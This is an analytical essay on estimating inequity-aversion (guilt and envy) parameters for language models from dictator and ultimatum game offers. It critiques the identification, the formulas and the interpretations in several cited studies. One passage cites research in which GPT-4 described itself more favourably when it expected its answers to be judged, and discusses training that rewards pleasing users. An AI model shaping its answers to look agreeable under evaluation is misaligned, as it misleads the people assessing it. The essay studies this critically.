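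That doesn't make it likely that OLMo 2 would destroy money to avoid being ahead, because the formula may be wrong for these offers. For example, a model that sometimes treated p as its own share of the pot would also produce some offers of 0.6.

None of the eight models satisfies both of Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions, β < 1 and β ≤ α, at any value of λ. Human estimates often violate the second restriction too, so this matters less than it may seem.

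### Comparing the estimates with people's

Once the notation matches, the average human guilt parameters in both versions of Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis refer to the same quantity as the language models' estimates. This quantity is a ratio of dollars to dollars, so it is the same whether payoffs are measured in dollars or in shares of the pot.

However, the human estimates mostly come from other tasks. In the July 2022 version of their paper, Nunnari and Pozzi sorted 28 studies by the tasks used to estimate guilt. Only one used a standard dictator game. Fifteen had people choose between fixed divisions of money in which more equality could mean a smaller total. In such a task, a person's payoff and their lead over the other person need not rise and fall together, so their choices can reveal a guilt parameter that dictator offers cannot determine.

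Human studies also differ in whether they fit the parameters to each person separately and report the average, or fit one pair of parameters to everyone's choices together. The pooled method is closer to fitting one pair to 120 responses from a language model. Nunnari and Pozzi found 23 pooled estimates, whose simple average for guilt was 0.20.

Part of the claim that language models are more averse to inequality than humans are holds despite these differences. If envy cannot be negative, all eight models in the table have a guilt parameter of at least 0.7, about twice the human average. If envy can be negative, as Nunnari and Pozzi found in some human studies, the lower limit falls to 1/2, still above the human average.

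Dictator offers alone don't show how far the models' guilt parameters exceed people's. Phi 4's could be 0.7, 1.5 or 10, depending on λ. Even a value above 1/2 is weak evidence of a difference from people, because 40 percent of people in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution also exceed 1/2. The comparison with 1/2 establishes that the eight models are most likely to offer half, which is clear from the offers without estimating the parameter.

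The comparison fails completely for envy, because each of the eight models could have an envy parameter of zero, 0.467 or 5 without any change in its predicted offers. Llama 4 Maverick's offers don't establish its published value of 3.30 either, since an envy parameter of zero fits them equally well if the guilt parameter is about 0.46 instead of 0.17.

### What the formula rules out

Cook and colleagues say that the Fehr-Schmidt model can rationalize essentially any behavior in the dictator game. Whether this is true depends on what we require the model to explain.

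Without noise, any series of offers up to one half is trivially consistent with the Fehr-Schmidt model, because a dictator with β = 1/2 is indifferent among these offers and so maximizes utility with any of them. Larger offers are inconsistent with the model as long as α isn't negative.

With noise, every offer has some chance of occurring, so no response can contradict the Fehr-Schmidt model outright. If α and β aren't negative, the model can also match any average offer between 0 and about 0.75. The upper limit arises because the dictator's utility always falls as the offer rises above half. The average comes to just under 0.75 when a very large λ makes offers from 0.5 to 1 almost equally likely and an even larger β makes lower offers very rare. The formula couldn't match a language model that gave away 0.8 of the pot on average.

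Matching the average offer is much easier than matching the whole distribution. Between offers of zero and one half, the predicted probability changes by the same factor at every step, so it must rise throughout, fall throughout or stay level. This rules out a peak at 0.3, as well as peaks at both zero and one half, as seen in Llama 4 Maverick's offers.

Maximum likelihood still returns a best fit when the offers have one of these shapes. The fitted parameters depend only on how far the offers fall short of half the pot on average and how far they exceed it on average. Suppose one language model always offers 0.3 of the pot, and another offers nothing 40 percent of the time and half the pot 60 percent of the time. Both fall short of half by 0.2 of the pot on average and never exceed it, so they get the same fit.

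| Offer | First model | Second model | Best fit to either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% | 15% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 0% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 60% | 25% |

The fitted formula does not describe either model's offers well. It gives the first model's only offer a probability of 17 percent, and it predicts that the second model will usually make offers that it never makes. Parameters of β = 0.5087, α = 0 and λ = 0.01 produce almost exactly these probabilities. But this λ is about a thirtieth of Phi 4's, so a researcher who judged the fit by λ would think it excellent.

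Cook and colleagues found that the offers of several models besides Maverick also had two peaks when they combined the responses to different wordings. They connect this with how strongly the wording affected the offers.

Offers from a group of human dictators also have two peaks, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumption of several types of people can explain. A researcher could likewise estimate how often a language model behaves like each type. This might describe the offers well, but it would give one model two guilt parameters for the same prompt, so reporting a single number as the model's concern for others would be misleading.

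### The dispute over Fehr and Schmidt's parameters

Economists were arguing about how freely researchers could choose these parameters long before anyone fitted them to a language model. Avner Shaked started the dispute with a pamphlet, *The Rhetoric of Inequity Aversion* (Shaked, 2005), which he emailed to more than 300 game theorists. In *Experimental economics* (Binmore and Shaked, 2010), he and Ken Binmore argued that experimental economics needed stricter standards. They used Fehr and Schmidt's work as a case study, arguing that its data did not support the claims made for inequity aversion.

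Part of the criticism concerned the 1999 paper, in which Fehr and Schmidt chose a parameter distribution to match ultimatum game results and then applied it to four other games. In their reply, *On Inequity Aversion* (Fehr and Schmidt, 2009), they say their critics took them to claim that they had found the only distribution that fits the ultimatum data. Fehr and Schmidt deny claiming this and agree that many other distributions would have fitted. They had called the exercise a crude first test, and they write that they would be happy to call it a "parameterization" instead of a calibration.

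Binmore and Shaked also accused Fehr and Schmidt of changing the parameters whenever new data required it. In three later papers about contracts between employers and workers, Fehr and Schmidt had replaced the original four types of people with two, assuming that 60 percent were entirely selfish and 40 percent had α = 2 and β = 0.6. They reply that these games would have been very tedious to solve with four types. They also point out that they used the same two types in all three papers, although the data would have been easier to fit with different values in each.

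Both distributions predict the same dictator offers, so those offers could not have shown which distribution is better. Their predictions differ in the ultimatum game. If a proposer offers a fifth of the pot, 70 percent of responders refuse under the original distribution and 40 percent refuse under the simplified one.

Eckel and Gintis (2010) also defended the theory, citing a considerable body of experiments in support of inequality aversion as a motive. Binmore and Shaked responded that neither reply had challenged any of their factual claims. They stressed that they regard social preferences as real and that they objected to conclusions that went beyond the data.

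The two sides disagreed less about identification than their tone suggests, since Fehr and Schmidt accepted that the ultimatum data did not determine the distribution. Their better defense is that they kept the numbers fixed and tested them on other games, where the predictions could fail and some did. In one contract experiment, the simplified distribution predicted an average effort of 5.4, close to the observed 5.2, but it predicted an average bonus of 6.2 when employers paid 10.4.

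The criticism about identification applies with more force to the language model estimates, because Cook and colleagues present their numbers as estimates, with standard errors, whereas Fehr and Schmidt could answer that they had never claimed to estimate anything. The contract papers also show how to run a stronger test, in which a researcher would keep a language model's fitted guilt and envy parameters fixed and use them to predict its choices in a game where those predictions could fail. Fitting a new guilt parameter for each prompt would invite Binmore and Shaked's charge of changing the parameters to suit the data.

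Part of Fehr and Schmidt's defense of their model does not carry over to language models. They argue that a simple model can predict average behavior well even when many individuals depart from it, but a guilt parameter for Llama 4 Maverick describes one system rather than the average of a population. They also acknowledge that their model was less successful with individual employers in the contract experiments. Some employers paid a bonus for a certain level of effort in one round and none for the same effort in another, and Fehr and Schmidt say it is unclear how to classify them. Maverick is hard to classify for the same reason, because its offers alternate.

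Fehr and Schmidt also criticized the alternative that Binmore and Shaked preferred, which was to explain behavior by the social norms that an experiment's framing evokes. They argued that unless the theory specifies in advance which norm applies, it can account for any result, and "a theoretical approach that is consistent with any outcome explains nothing." By that standard, the Fehr-Schmidt formula has content in the dictator game, because it rules out either a peak at 0.3 or peaks at both zero and one half. But researchers benefit from this only if they check the shape of the offers, since the fitting procedure will return a guilt parameter for Maverick whether or not the formula describes Maverick's behavior.

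## Whether an even split shows fairness or a default answer

In *Playing games with GPT*, Brookins and DeBacker (2024) had GPT-3.5 play the dictator game in June 2023 and compared its gifts with those of people in laboratory experiments. GPT-3.5 tended to give away half the pot, more than people usually give. Brookins and DeBacker interpreted this as a tendency toward fairness.

An even split could show fairness, since any β above 1/2 in the Fehr-Schmidt formula leads to one. But half is also the obvious answer when someone asks for a division between two people. A language model that chose half for that reason would make the same offers whatever the recipient's payoff was.

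### Making gifts worth more or less

Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, repeated the experiment with a multiplier on gifts. With a multiplier of 4, for example, each dollar the dictator gives up becomes four dollars for the recipient. They added the multiplier to separate inequality aversion from altruism, which means valuing the recipient's payoff regardless of who has more, and from focal answers, which are given because they are obvious.

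Suppose a dictator has $10 and the recipient gets m dollars for each dollar given. Giving a dollar costs the dictator a dollar and shrinks the dictator's lead by 1 + m dollars, so a dictator with Fehr-Schmidt preferences gives if β is greater than 1/(1 + m). This dictator stops when the payoffs are equal, at a gift of 10/(1 + m). With a multiplier of 4, the gift is $2 and both players end up with $8. With a multiplier of 0.25, the gift is $8 and both players end up with $2, but only a dictator with β above 0.8 would give that much.

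Many altruists do the opposite and give more when the multiplier is larger, because each dollar then does more good. The table shows the best gift for several kinds of dictator.

| Dictator | Multiplier 0.25 | Multiplier 1 | Multiplier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.9 | $8 | $5 | $2 |
| Inequality-averse, β = 0.6 | $0 | $5 | $2 |
| Altruist who adds the square roots of the payoffs | $2 | $5 | $8 |
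| Altruist who adds the logarithms of the payoffs | $5 | $5 | $5 |
| Focal answer of one half | $5 | $5 | $5 |

All five give $5 in the ordinary game, where the multiplier is 1, so Brookins and DeBacker's result is compatible with any of them.

Dodivers and Rafai concluded that GPT-3.5's gifts were a focal answer rather than an expression of fairness. They also tested the more advanced GPT-4o and found that altruism explained its choices better than inequality aversion did.

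GPT-3.5's constant gifts of one half count against inequality aversion but not against every kind of altruism, because an altruist whose utility adds the logarithms of both payoffs also gives half at every multiplier, as the fourth row shows. Giving the recipient some money at the start would distinguish this altruism from a focal answer. If the recipient already had $6 and the multiplier were 1, the altruist would give only $2, while a model with a focal answer would still give $5. The focal answer is the simpler explanation, though, because altruism would require exactly this utility function, with equal weights on the two players.

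The GPT-4o result is hard to fit with the Fehr-Schmidt model. An altruist may keep giving after the payoffs are equal and end up with less than the recipient. In the model, a dictator does this only if α is below −1/(1 + m), which is −0.2 when the multiplier m is 4. Fehr and Schmidt's restrictions rule out negative values of α, and so does fitting the parameters as logarithms. If GPT-4o is an altruist, a guilt parameter fitted to its ordinary dictator offers would poorly predict its giving when gifts are worth more to the recipient than to the dictator.

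Both models are several generations old, and their results matter mainly because the models needed different explanations despite coming from the same company. Finding that one model's even splits are focal therefore doesn't establish that those of OLMo 2 or Phi 4 are too.

### Norms, recall and agreeable answers

A dictator may also give half because other people approve of it. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, describe this motive with a formula from earlier research on cooperation. A person's utility is their own payoff minus a penalty for falling short of a social norm, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. If the norm is one half, the utility of offering a share p below one half is

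U = (1 − p) − γ · (1/2 − p)²

where γ is the strength of the desire to follow the norm. The best offer is 1/2 − 1/(2γ), or zero if γ is 1 or less. Someone with γ = 5 offers 0.4, and someone with γ = 10 offers 0.45. The formula can therefore account for a peak just below one half, which the standard Fehr-Schmidt formula cannot.

However, the dictator's lead is 1 − 2p, so this penalty equals γ/4 times the square of the lead. This is the same function as in Fehr and Schmidt's variant of inequality aversion, where the penalty grows faster than the lead. Ordinary dictator offers therefore cannot distinguish a person who follows the norm from one with that kind of inequality aversion. The two behave differently only when the norm is not an equal payoff. For example, Niszczota and Antoniou note that dictators who worked for the money may see the recipient as less deserving. A norm follower could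 then give less than half, while someone who only disliked inequality would give the same as before.

Niszczota and Antoniou measured the norm by asking 1,153 people in the United Kingdom to rate how socially appropriate each of 11 ways of splitting £10 was. Participants could earn an extra 50 pence by matching the most common rating, which encouraged them to report what others thought and not just their own opinion. About half rated splits by a human dictator, and the rest rated splits by a language model to which a person had delegated the decision.

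Participants judged offers from language models to be less appropriate than offers from people, although the most common response did not change. So people don't seem to excuse language models from the norm. Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and a model could pick up the norm from those ratings as well as from written text. But the experiment measured people's opinions, so it is not evidence that any language model follows the norm.

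A model could also split evenly because it recalls published research, but its offer would depend on which research it recalls. The textbook solution for selfish players is to offer nothing, as Gemma 3 did. A model that reproduced the results of human dictator games would offer nothing about twice as often as exactly half. Only the ultimatum game literature, which the models' rationales tended to cite, would lead a model to offer 0.4 or 0.5 most of the time.

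If recall affects offers, they should change when the model doesn't recognize the game. Offers generally moved toward zero when Cook and colleagues rewrote the dictator game as a currency trade. But the new wording also removes the sense of sharing money with someone, which should weaken the influence of norms, focal answers and concern for the other player.

Cook and colleagues warn that training models to please users may favor answers that look fair. They cite Salecha and colleagues (2024), who found that GPT-4 described itself as more extroverted and emotionally stable when the context suggested that someone would judge its answers.

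If a model's even splits came mainly from a tendency to please the user, it should offer more when the user is the recipient than when the recipient is an unknown Player B. Cook and colleagues' published regressions give mixed results. Phi 4 offered the user about 0.54 of the pot and Player B about 0.45. Llama 4 Maverick offered the user about 0.20 and Player B almost nothing. But Mistral Small 3.2 offered the user about 0.29 and Player B 0.51, so a tendency to please the user can't explain its even splits. Training might instead have made fair-sounding answers a habit regardless of who receives the money. Offers alone would hardly distinguish such a habit from following a norm.

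### Choosing, predicting and recommending

In a dictator game, a researcher can ask a model what it chooses, what it predicts a person would choose, or what it thinks a person ought to choose. The model may answer one of these questions when the researcher meant another. One prompt that Cook and colleagues print ends with "What should Player A choose for p?" This could mean the most profitable offer, which is zero, or the fairest one, which is one half.

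People commonly regard an even split as the most appropriate, but only a minority choose it as dictators. Most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested made offers much closer to what people consider appropriate than to what people actually offer.

Capraro, Di Paolo and Pizziol (2024), in *Assessing Large Language Models' ability to predict how humans balance self-interest*, collected the instructions for 108 dictator games that researchers had run with people in 12 countries. For each game, they asked GPT-4 to predict how 1,000 people living in the country where it was run would choose, and compared its prediction with what the participants had done.

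In the 94 standard games, people gave 30.6 percent on average, while GPT-4 predicted 42.4 percent. For 41 of the studies, Capraro and colleagues could also compare the whole distribution of gifts.

| Gift | GPT-4's prediction | Actual share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 22.3% | 34.7% |
| Half | 15.7% | 25.9% |
| Everything | 21.6% | 8.5% |

GPT-4 correctly predicted peaks at all three gifts, but it expected far too many people to give everything away. It may also have predicted more even splits than the table shows. In the paper's worked example, GPT-4 estimated that 350 of 1,000 people would split the money evenly, but the frequencies recorded for that example don't include 0.35, though this could be a misprint.

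GPT-4 also overestimated people's generosity in other versions of the game. When dictators could take money as well as give it, the average gift was −0.167, meaning that people took money on balance, but GPT-4 predicted an average of 0.176. In another version, dictators had to transfer everything or nothing, and the instructions varied the verb used to describe the choice. When the verb was "boost", only 5 percent of people made the altruistic choice, but GPT-4 predicted 36.8 percent.

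These errors are evidence against simple recall, at least in GPT-4's predictions. If GPT-4 had been repeating published results, it should have been more accurate on frequently cited experiments and on those published before its training data ended in 2021. Capraro and colleagues found that neither citations nor publication date had a statistically significant effect on its accuracy.

A language model could still be making a prediction when a researcher asks it to choose. If GPT-4 picked each offer at random from its predicted distribution, it would often give nothing and often give everything. If it reported the predicted average, it would offer about 0.42, not far below the average offers of most of the models that Cook and colleagues tested. So a model's average offer can't rule out that it is predicting. A model that offers exactly half nearly every time, however, is more likely to be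 stating a norm or a focal answer. Researchers could check this by asking the same model all three questions about the same pot. If it gave the same answer to all three, its offers wouldn't show that it was making a choice of its own.

### Changing the offer from inside the model

Researchers can also intervene in a model's computations and measure how its offers change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues did this in *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta released in 2024. As the model processes a prompt, it computes a long list of numbers at each of its 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate neural networks that approximate each list as a combination of a few features. Many features correspond to a recognizable topic or concept, which often makes them easier to interpret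 than the original numbers.

They gave the model $100 to divide and used pairs of prompts that differed in one word, describing the model as either a "generous" or a "selfish" decision maker. To measure the offer, they took the ten most probable next tokens, kept those that were valid amounts, and averaged those amounts, weighted by probability. The model therefore could not write out any reasoning before answering.

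The model gave 22.1 percent of the pot as a selfish decision maker, 49.1 percent as a generous one, and 46.4 percent when the prompt assigned no role. Telling it to be generous added less than three percentage points. A more altruistic dictator could have given $70 or the whole $100, but the model's average stayed near half. This is easier to explain by a focal answer, a norm or inequality aversion than by altruism, because each of the three would lead the model to give half and no more.

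Zhang and colleagues looked for features connected with the difference between the two roles by comparing the model's internal states under the original pair of prompts and eight variations. They selected 2,048 features, or 0.024 percent of the total, that differed in the same direction every time. Of these, 328 were relatively more active on problems that need several steps of reasoning, such as school mathematics, and 327 on quicker judgments, such as whether a sentence expresses a positive sentiment.

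They used activation patching to test whether these features affect the offer. They ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of selected features with those recorded under the selfish prompt. Replacing the reasoning-related features lowered the average offer by 10.3 percentage points, more than a third of the difference between the two prompts. Replacing the features related to quick judgments lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random selection of the remaining features lowered it by 0.6 points.

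Zhang and colleagues then combined the differences between the generous and selfish prompts into a steering vector, a list of numbers they could add to the model's internal state at each layer. When the prompt assigned no role, adding the vector moved gifts toward an even split, and subtracting it moved them toward zero.

The same vector also changed behavior in other games. In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and can return some. The model normally invested 16.4 percent of its money. Adding the vector raised this to 43.2 percent, and subtracting it lowered it to 2.8 percent.

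As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the vector to three short numerical puzzles unrelated to sharing, and the answers hardly changed. The vector therefore doesn't simply push every number up or down. But a vector that made the model more likely to divide things equally would also pass this test, because the puzzles don't involve dividing anything. A better control would be a task in which the model splits a budget but nobody else has a stake. They did steer the model in budget tasks about risk and patience, though their reason was that these attitudes may be correlated with social preferences.

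Despite the paper's title, the vector may not represent altruism. In the ultimatum game, adding it raised the smallest offer the model would accept as a responder. An altruistic responder should accept smaller offers, because refusing takes money from the proposer as well. Higher demands make more sense if the vector moves the model toward equal shares. The words the selected features promote are also ambiguous. They include "split" and "equal" for fairness and "zero" and "minimal" for self-interest, and they could equally be part of how the model represents the players' interests or how it represents the answer.

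Cook and colleagues used a similar method, which they call control vectors, on Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2. They worked directly with the models' internal states, without sparse autoencoders. Both prompts in a pair described the currency trade, but one told the model that it was "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other that it was "a fair and equitable agent". They used many such pairs to average out differences in wording, then added the resulting vector at varying strengths and sampled about 100 responses at each strength.

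The vector only slightly changed answers about the currency trade, which already encouraged selfish offers. In the ordinary dictator game, it moved offers considerably, toward zero when applied in one direction and toward one half when applied in the other. Even Gemma 3, which otherwise offered nothing, moved toward an even split when the vector was applied at extreme strengths. The prompts used to build the vector did not include this game, so its effect here suggests that it captured something more general than how to answer one question. It may still have captured little more than an instruction to be fair, and half is the obvious way to follow that instruction.

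Both studies show that changing certain internal states changes the offer, but not that these states produce an even split when nobody has told the model to be fair or generous. Both teams identified the states by giving a model opposing instructions, so the vectors may mainly reproduce the effect of those instructions. Subtracting a vector doesn't settle the question, because it pushes the model toward the selfish role. A more direct test would be to switch off the relevant features under a neutral prompt and see whether the model still offered half.

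Steering also does not identify the model's preferences. An even split could come from inequality aversion, a norm or a focal answer. Each would depend on some internal state, and changing that state could move offers between zero and one half. Even if the motive were inequality aversion, the steered offers would show little more than whether β was above or below 1/2.

Combining steering with multipliers could help distinguish fairness from a default answer. Zhang and colleagues ran the dictator game with multipliers of 0.25 and 4 and report that adding the steering vector increased gifts and subtracting it reduced them. If the vector strengthened inequality aversion, adding enough of it should bring gifts close to $80 out of $100 at the lower multiplier and $20 at the higher one. Gifts near $50 at both would suggest that it strengthened the default answer instead.

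## Estimates taken from the ultimatum game

The offers that a responder rejects in the ultimatum game can provide evidence of envy, while dictator offers provide almost none. Several studies of language models have used these rejections to estimate α. They have also tried to estimate β from the same game, but this works much less well.

### Separate tasks for envy and guilt

These studies draw on the method in *A Within-Subject Analysis of Other-Regarding Preferences* by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann (2010; journal version 2011). The researchers had 72 people play four games for up to £20 and paid each person for one game, chosen at random. They estimated envy from one game and guilt from another.

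For envy, they asked each responder in an ultimatum game whether they would accept each whole-pound offer from £0 to £20. As in Fehr and Schmidt's own calculation, accepting s pounds is worth s − α(20 − 2s) and refusing is worth zero, so a responder who doesn't mind either way has

α = s / (20 − 2s)

Someone who accepts £5 but refuses £4 must be indifferent to some offer between the two. Blanco and colleagues take the midpoint, £4.50, which gives an α of 4.5/11, or 0.41.

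For guilt, they wrote a modified dictator game with 21 choices. One option was always £20 for the dictator and nothing for the other player. The alternative gave both players the same amount, which rose from £0 each in the first choice to £20 each in the last. Taking the £20 is worth 20 − 20β, and receiving x pounds each is worth x. A dictator who is indifferent between them has

β = 1 − x/20

Someone who switches to the equal option at £8 each is indifferent between the two options at about £7.50 each, so their β is 0.625. They would give up £12.50 to remove a £20 lead over the other player.

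In the list, the cost of removing a dollar of inequality changes from one choice to the next, so the point at which a person switches shows how much they would pay to remove it. Ordinary dictator offers can't give such a figure, because that cost is always the same. The list can even detect a β of about 1 or more, as with two people who preferred nothing for either player to £20 for themselves.

Blanco and colleagues could calculate both parameters for 61 people. The envy estimates were distributed much as Fehr and Schmidt had assumed, but 56 percent of people had a β of at least 0.5, compared with the expected 40 percent. The two parameters were uncorrelated, and 23 of the 61 people had more guilt than envy.

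### Fear of refusal

Fehr and Schmidt estimated guilt (β) from proposers' offers in the ultimatum game. Blanco and colleagues give three reasons not to. An offer depends on what the proposer expects the responder to refuse, as well as on β. If enough responders refuse low offers, even a selfish proposer should offer half. And at best, the offers sort people into three broad ranges of β.

Their data illustrate the second reason. About 13 percent of the responders refused everything below an even split, and others refused somewhat fewer offers. A proposer who offered between £6 and £9 would have earned £9.00 to £9.60 on average, while one who offered £10 would have earned £10. Proposers who knew how the responders would behave should have offered half whether their own β was 0 or 0.9, so their offers would contain no information about guilt.

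Only 48 percent offered half, so many proposers either misjudged the responders or cared about something else. Because the same people had also completed the list of choices, Blanco and colleagues could check whether guilt explained who offered half. A person with β above 1/2 should offer half however they expect responders to react. Of the 33 such people, 18 offered half, compared with 11 of the 26 people with β below 1/2, and the difference was not statistically significant.

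The Fehr-Schmidt model matched the totals much better than it matched individual choices. It predicted at least 33 even splits and there were 29, but these often came from people for whom it had not predicted one. The public-good game gave a similar result. Twenty people had too little guilt to contribute anything, according to the model, and 17 people contributed nothing, but 13 of the 20 did contribute. Research on language models aims to describe a single system, so a match in the totals would not be enough. Abels and colleagues make the related point that generosity in games played with a partner may reflect a wrong belief about what the partner will do.

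### A guilt formula that runs backwards

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, applied this approach to nine language models released by early 2024, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and LLaMa 2. Each model played both proposer and responder and received every prompt 100 times at a temperature of 1.

The models first took a competence test, in which they had to calculate correctly how much each player would receive from their offer or response. A model passed if more than 80 percent of its answers were valid, and six of the nine did.

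Ross and colleagues report that these models had higher guilt parameters and lower envy parameters than people. The caption to this result refers to 56 game settings, but the appendix describes ten for the ultimatum game. Their gambling game has 56 settings, so the number in the caption may be an error.

For a pot of P dollars, the appendix gives these formulas:

α = s / (P − 2s)

β = 1 − (average offer / P)

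In the first formula, which is Blanco and colleagues' formula for envy, s is the smallest offer that the model accepts more than half the time. The second resembles their formula for guilt, but it replaces x, the equal payoff from the list of choices, with the proposer's average offer. This reverses the formula's meaning, because a small x means that a person would sacrifice a lot for equality, while a small offer in the ultimatum game means that the proposer is trying to keep most of the money. The new formula gives a β of 1 to a proposer who offers nothing and a β of 0 to one who gives everything away.

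The table applies the formula to the average offers that Ross and colleagues report. The last row applies it to the people in Blanco and colleagues' ultimatum game.

| Proposer | Average offer | Guilt (β) from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 62% | 0.38 |
| LLaMa 2 13B | 56% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 51% | 0.49 |
| Claude 2.1 | 50% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 47% | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 46% | 0.54 |
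| People | 40% | 0.60 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave away the most and has the lowest guilt parameter. All six models are above the human average of 0.315 implied by Fehr and Schmidt's distribution, which Ross and colleagues used for their comparison. But applying the same formula to people gives them a higher guilt parameter than any of the six models. The finding that the models have higher guilt parameters than people therefore comes from measuring the two in different ways.

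The finding on envy is more reliable, because the formula matches the task. But the finding doesn't hold for LLaMa 2 13B, which refused every offer. Ross and colleagues describe its envy parameter, α, as extremely large and leave it out of their figure. No value of α explains this behavior. An even split is worth half the pot to a responder whatever α and β are, so a responder with Fehr-Schmidt preferences never refuses one. LLaMa 2 13B had passed the competence test, and as a proposer it offered 56 percent on average. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that a model can pass the test without understanding the game.

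They also measured how consistent the offers were. The typical spread within a pot ranged from 2 percentage points for GPT-4 to 21 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the spread across pots ranged from 1 to 7 points. For every model, the across-pot figure is one third of the within-pot figure, after rounding. Dividing the within-pot figure by the square root of nine, the number of whole-dollar pots from $2 to $10, would produce exactly this pattern. The across-pot figure may therefore contain no separate information about consistency across pots, in which case its small size is not evidence that pot size hardly mattered.

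### What whole-dollar offers do to the estimates

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, ran a similar experiment with Gemma-7B, a small open-weight model from Google. They used pots from 2 to 10, allowed only whole-number offers, and ran each configuration 100 times. Gemma's acceptance threshold was close to 1, which they interpret as accepting any positive offer. They estimate α at about 0.454 and β at about 0.542.

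A responder who accepts $1 from a pot of n dollars ends up n − 2 dollars behind, so accepting is worth 1 − α(n − 2), which is at least zero if α is no more than 1/(n − 2). Acceptance therefore sets an upper limit on envy, which could have any smaller value, including zero. A responder with no envy accepts $1 from every pot but is indifferent to an offer of nothing and may well refuse it, in which case the smallest offer they accept is $1.

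Setting s = 1 in the envy formula gives exactly 1/(n − 2), the upper limit. The table shows the score a responder with no envy would get and the result of using the midpoint between $0 and $1, as Blanco and colleagues did.

| Pot | Estimated α, using $1 | Estimated α, using the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| $4 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| $5 | 0.33 | 0.13 |
| $6 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| $10 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
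| $20 | 0.06 | 0.03 |

The responder's true α is zero in every row. It would look more envious than the average person in Fehr and Schmidt's distribution with a $3 pot, and much less so with a $10 pot. The estimates in the middle column average 0.34 over the eight pots from $3 to $10.

When the total is $2, the formula breaks down because an offer of $1 is an even split, which makes the denominator zero. The formula can also give a negative α for a very envious responder. With $3 to divide, a responder with an α of 1.5 refuses $1 and accepts $2, but entering s = 2 gives an α of −2.

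These problems matter less in the original experiment. The £20 pot makes the steps small, and Blanco and colleagues used tests that depend only on participants' rank order. Studies of language models, however, compare the size of α with human values, so the rounding directly affects their conclusions.

Gemma's published α is inconsistent with its behavior. If Gemma accepted $1 out of $10, its α could be at most 0.125. A responder with an α of 0.454 would demand about 24 percent of the pot and so would refuse $1 or $2. Corazzini and colleagues' conclusion that Gemma is less envious than people still holds, because the rounding pushes the estimate upward. The same is true of Ross and colleagues' models that accepted very low offers, although "weak envy" may be no envy at all.

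The guilt estimate, β, is harder to interpret because Corazzini and colleagues base it on the average offer but don't print a formula. If they used the formula from Ross and colleagues, Gemma's average offer was 45.8 percent, which fits the 46 to 48 percent they report for a version in which the players had a gender. In that case a high β indicates less generosity, the opposite of how they read it. Their suggestion that Gemma was more considerate of others in the role of a woman is then also backwards, to the extent that it rests on the higher β in that role.

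Whole-dollar offers affect this figure too, because nobody can offer exactly half of $3, $5, $7 or $9. A proposer who always offered half, rounded down, would give 45.6 percent on average over the nine pots, for a β of 0.544 by the formula. Gemma's estimate is 0.542, so it may simply be offering about half, rounded down, and a selfish proposer who feared refusal might make the same offers. Corazzini and colleagues highlight that Gemma's β exceeds its α, the reverse of the usual assumption about people, but the offers don't establish that Gemma has any guilt.

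### Proposals above one half

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, gave the proposer's role to six models released between 2023 and 2025, with pots from $10 to $10,000. They also asked each model for the smallest share it would accept, as a number between 0 and 1, which avoids the whole-dollar problem. The prompts varied in whether each player was a person or an AI, and the averages below combine all versions of the prompt. The last column shows the result of applying the envy formula to the average minimum share.

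| Model | Average share proposed | Average minimum accepted | Implied envy (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill 32B | 33.1% | 16.5% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% | 1.3 |

Some of the averages combine very different answers. Llama 3.2 generally demanded at least half, but it accepted almost anything when it played for itself against another AI, so an α of 1.3 describes neither kind of answer. Llama 3.3's average proposal of 44 percent includes a version of the game, also between two AIs, in which it offered more than 90 percent.

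GPT-5 mini's proposals are close to what textbook theory predicts for selfish players. When it advised a person playing against another person, it suggested offering about 3.5 percent of a $10 pot. If people refuse anything under 25 percent, as Araujo and Uhlig assume, this advice loses more than 90 percent of the attainable payoff.

Fehr and Schmidt proved that their model excludes offers above one half. As in the dictator game, each dollar offered beyond an even split lowers the proposer's utility by 1 + 2α, which is a loss for every α of zero or more. Offering more than half also does not reduce the risk of refusal, since responders in the model always accept an even split. Such an offer could be a best choice only if α were below −1/2, meaning that the proposer valued the other player's lead. Adding noise to the model allows occasional offers above half but not an average above 90 percent.

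Mistral 7B's behavior is also inconsistent between the two roles. An α of 7.1 implies an intense dislike of being behind, yet Mistral proposed divisions that would leave it with 38 percent on average. With that α, such a division would have a utility of about −1.4, which is worse than the zero it would get from a refusal.

Araujo and Uhlig at first called the generous proposals an "altruistic mode" and suggested that training models to be helpful and polite might have caused it. But the reason given in the models' written rationales was mostly to get the responder to accept. In a revised abstract, they write that the altruistic offers reflect the risk of rejection. This explanation also rests on uncertain evidence, because, as they warned in the earlier version, a rationale doesn't reliably show how a model reached its number.

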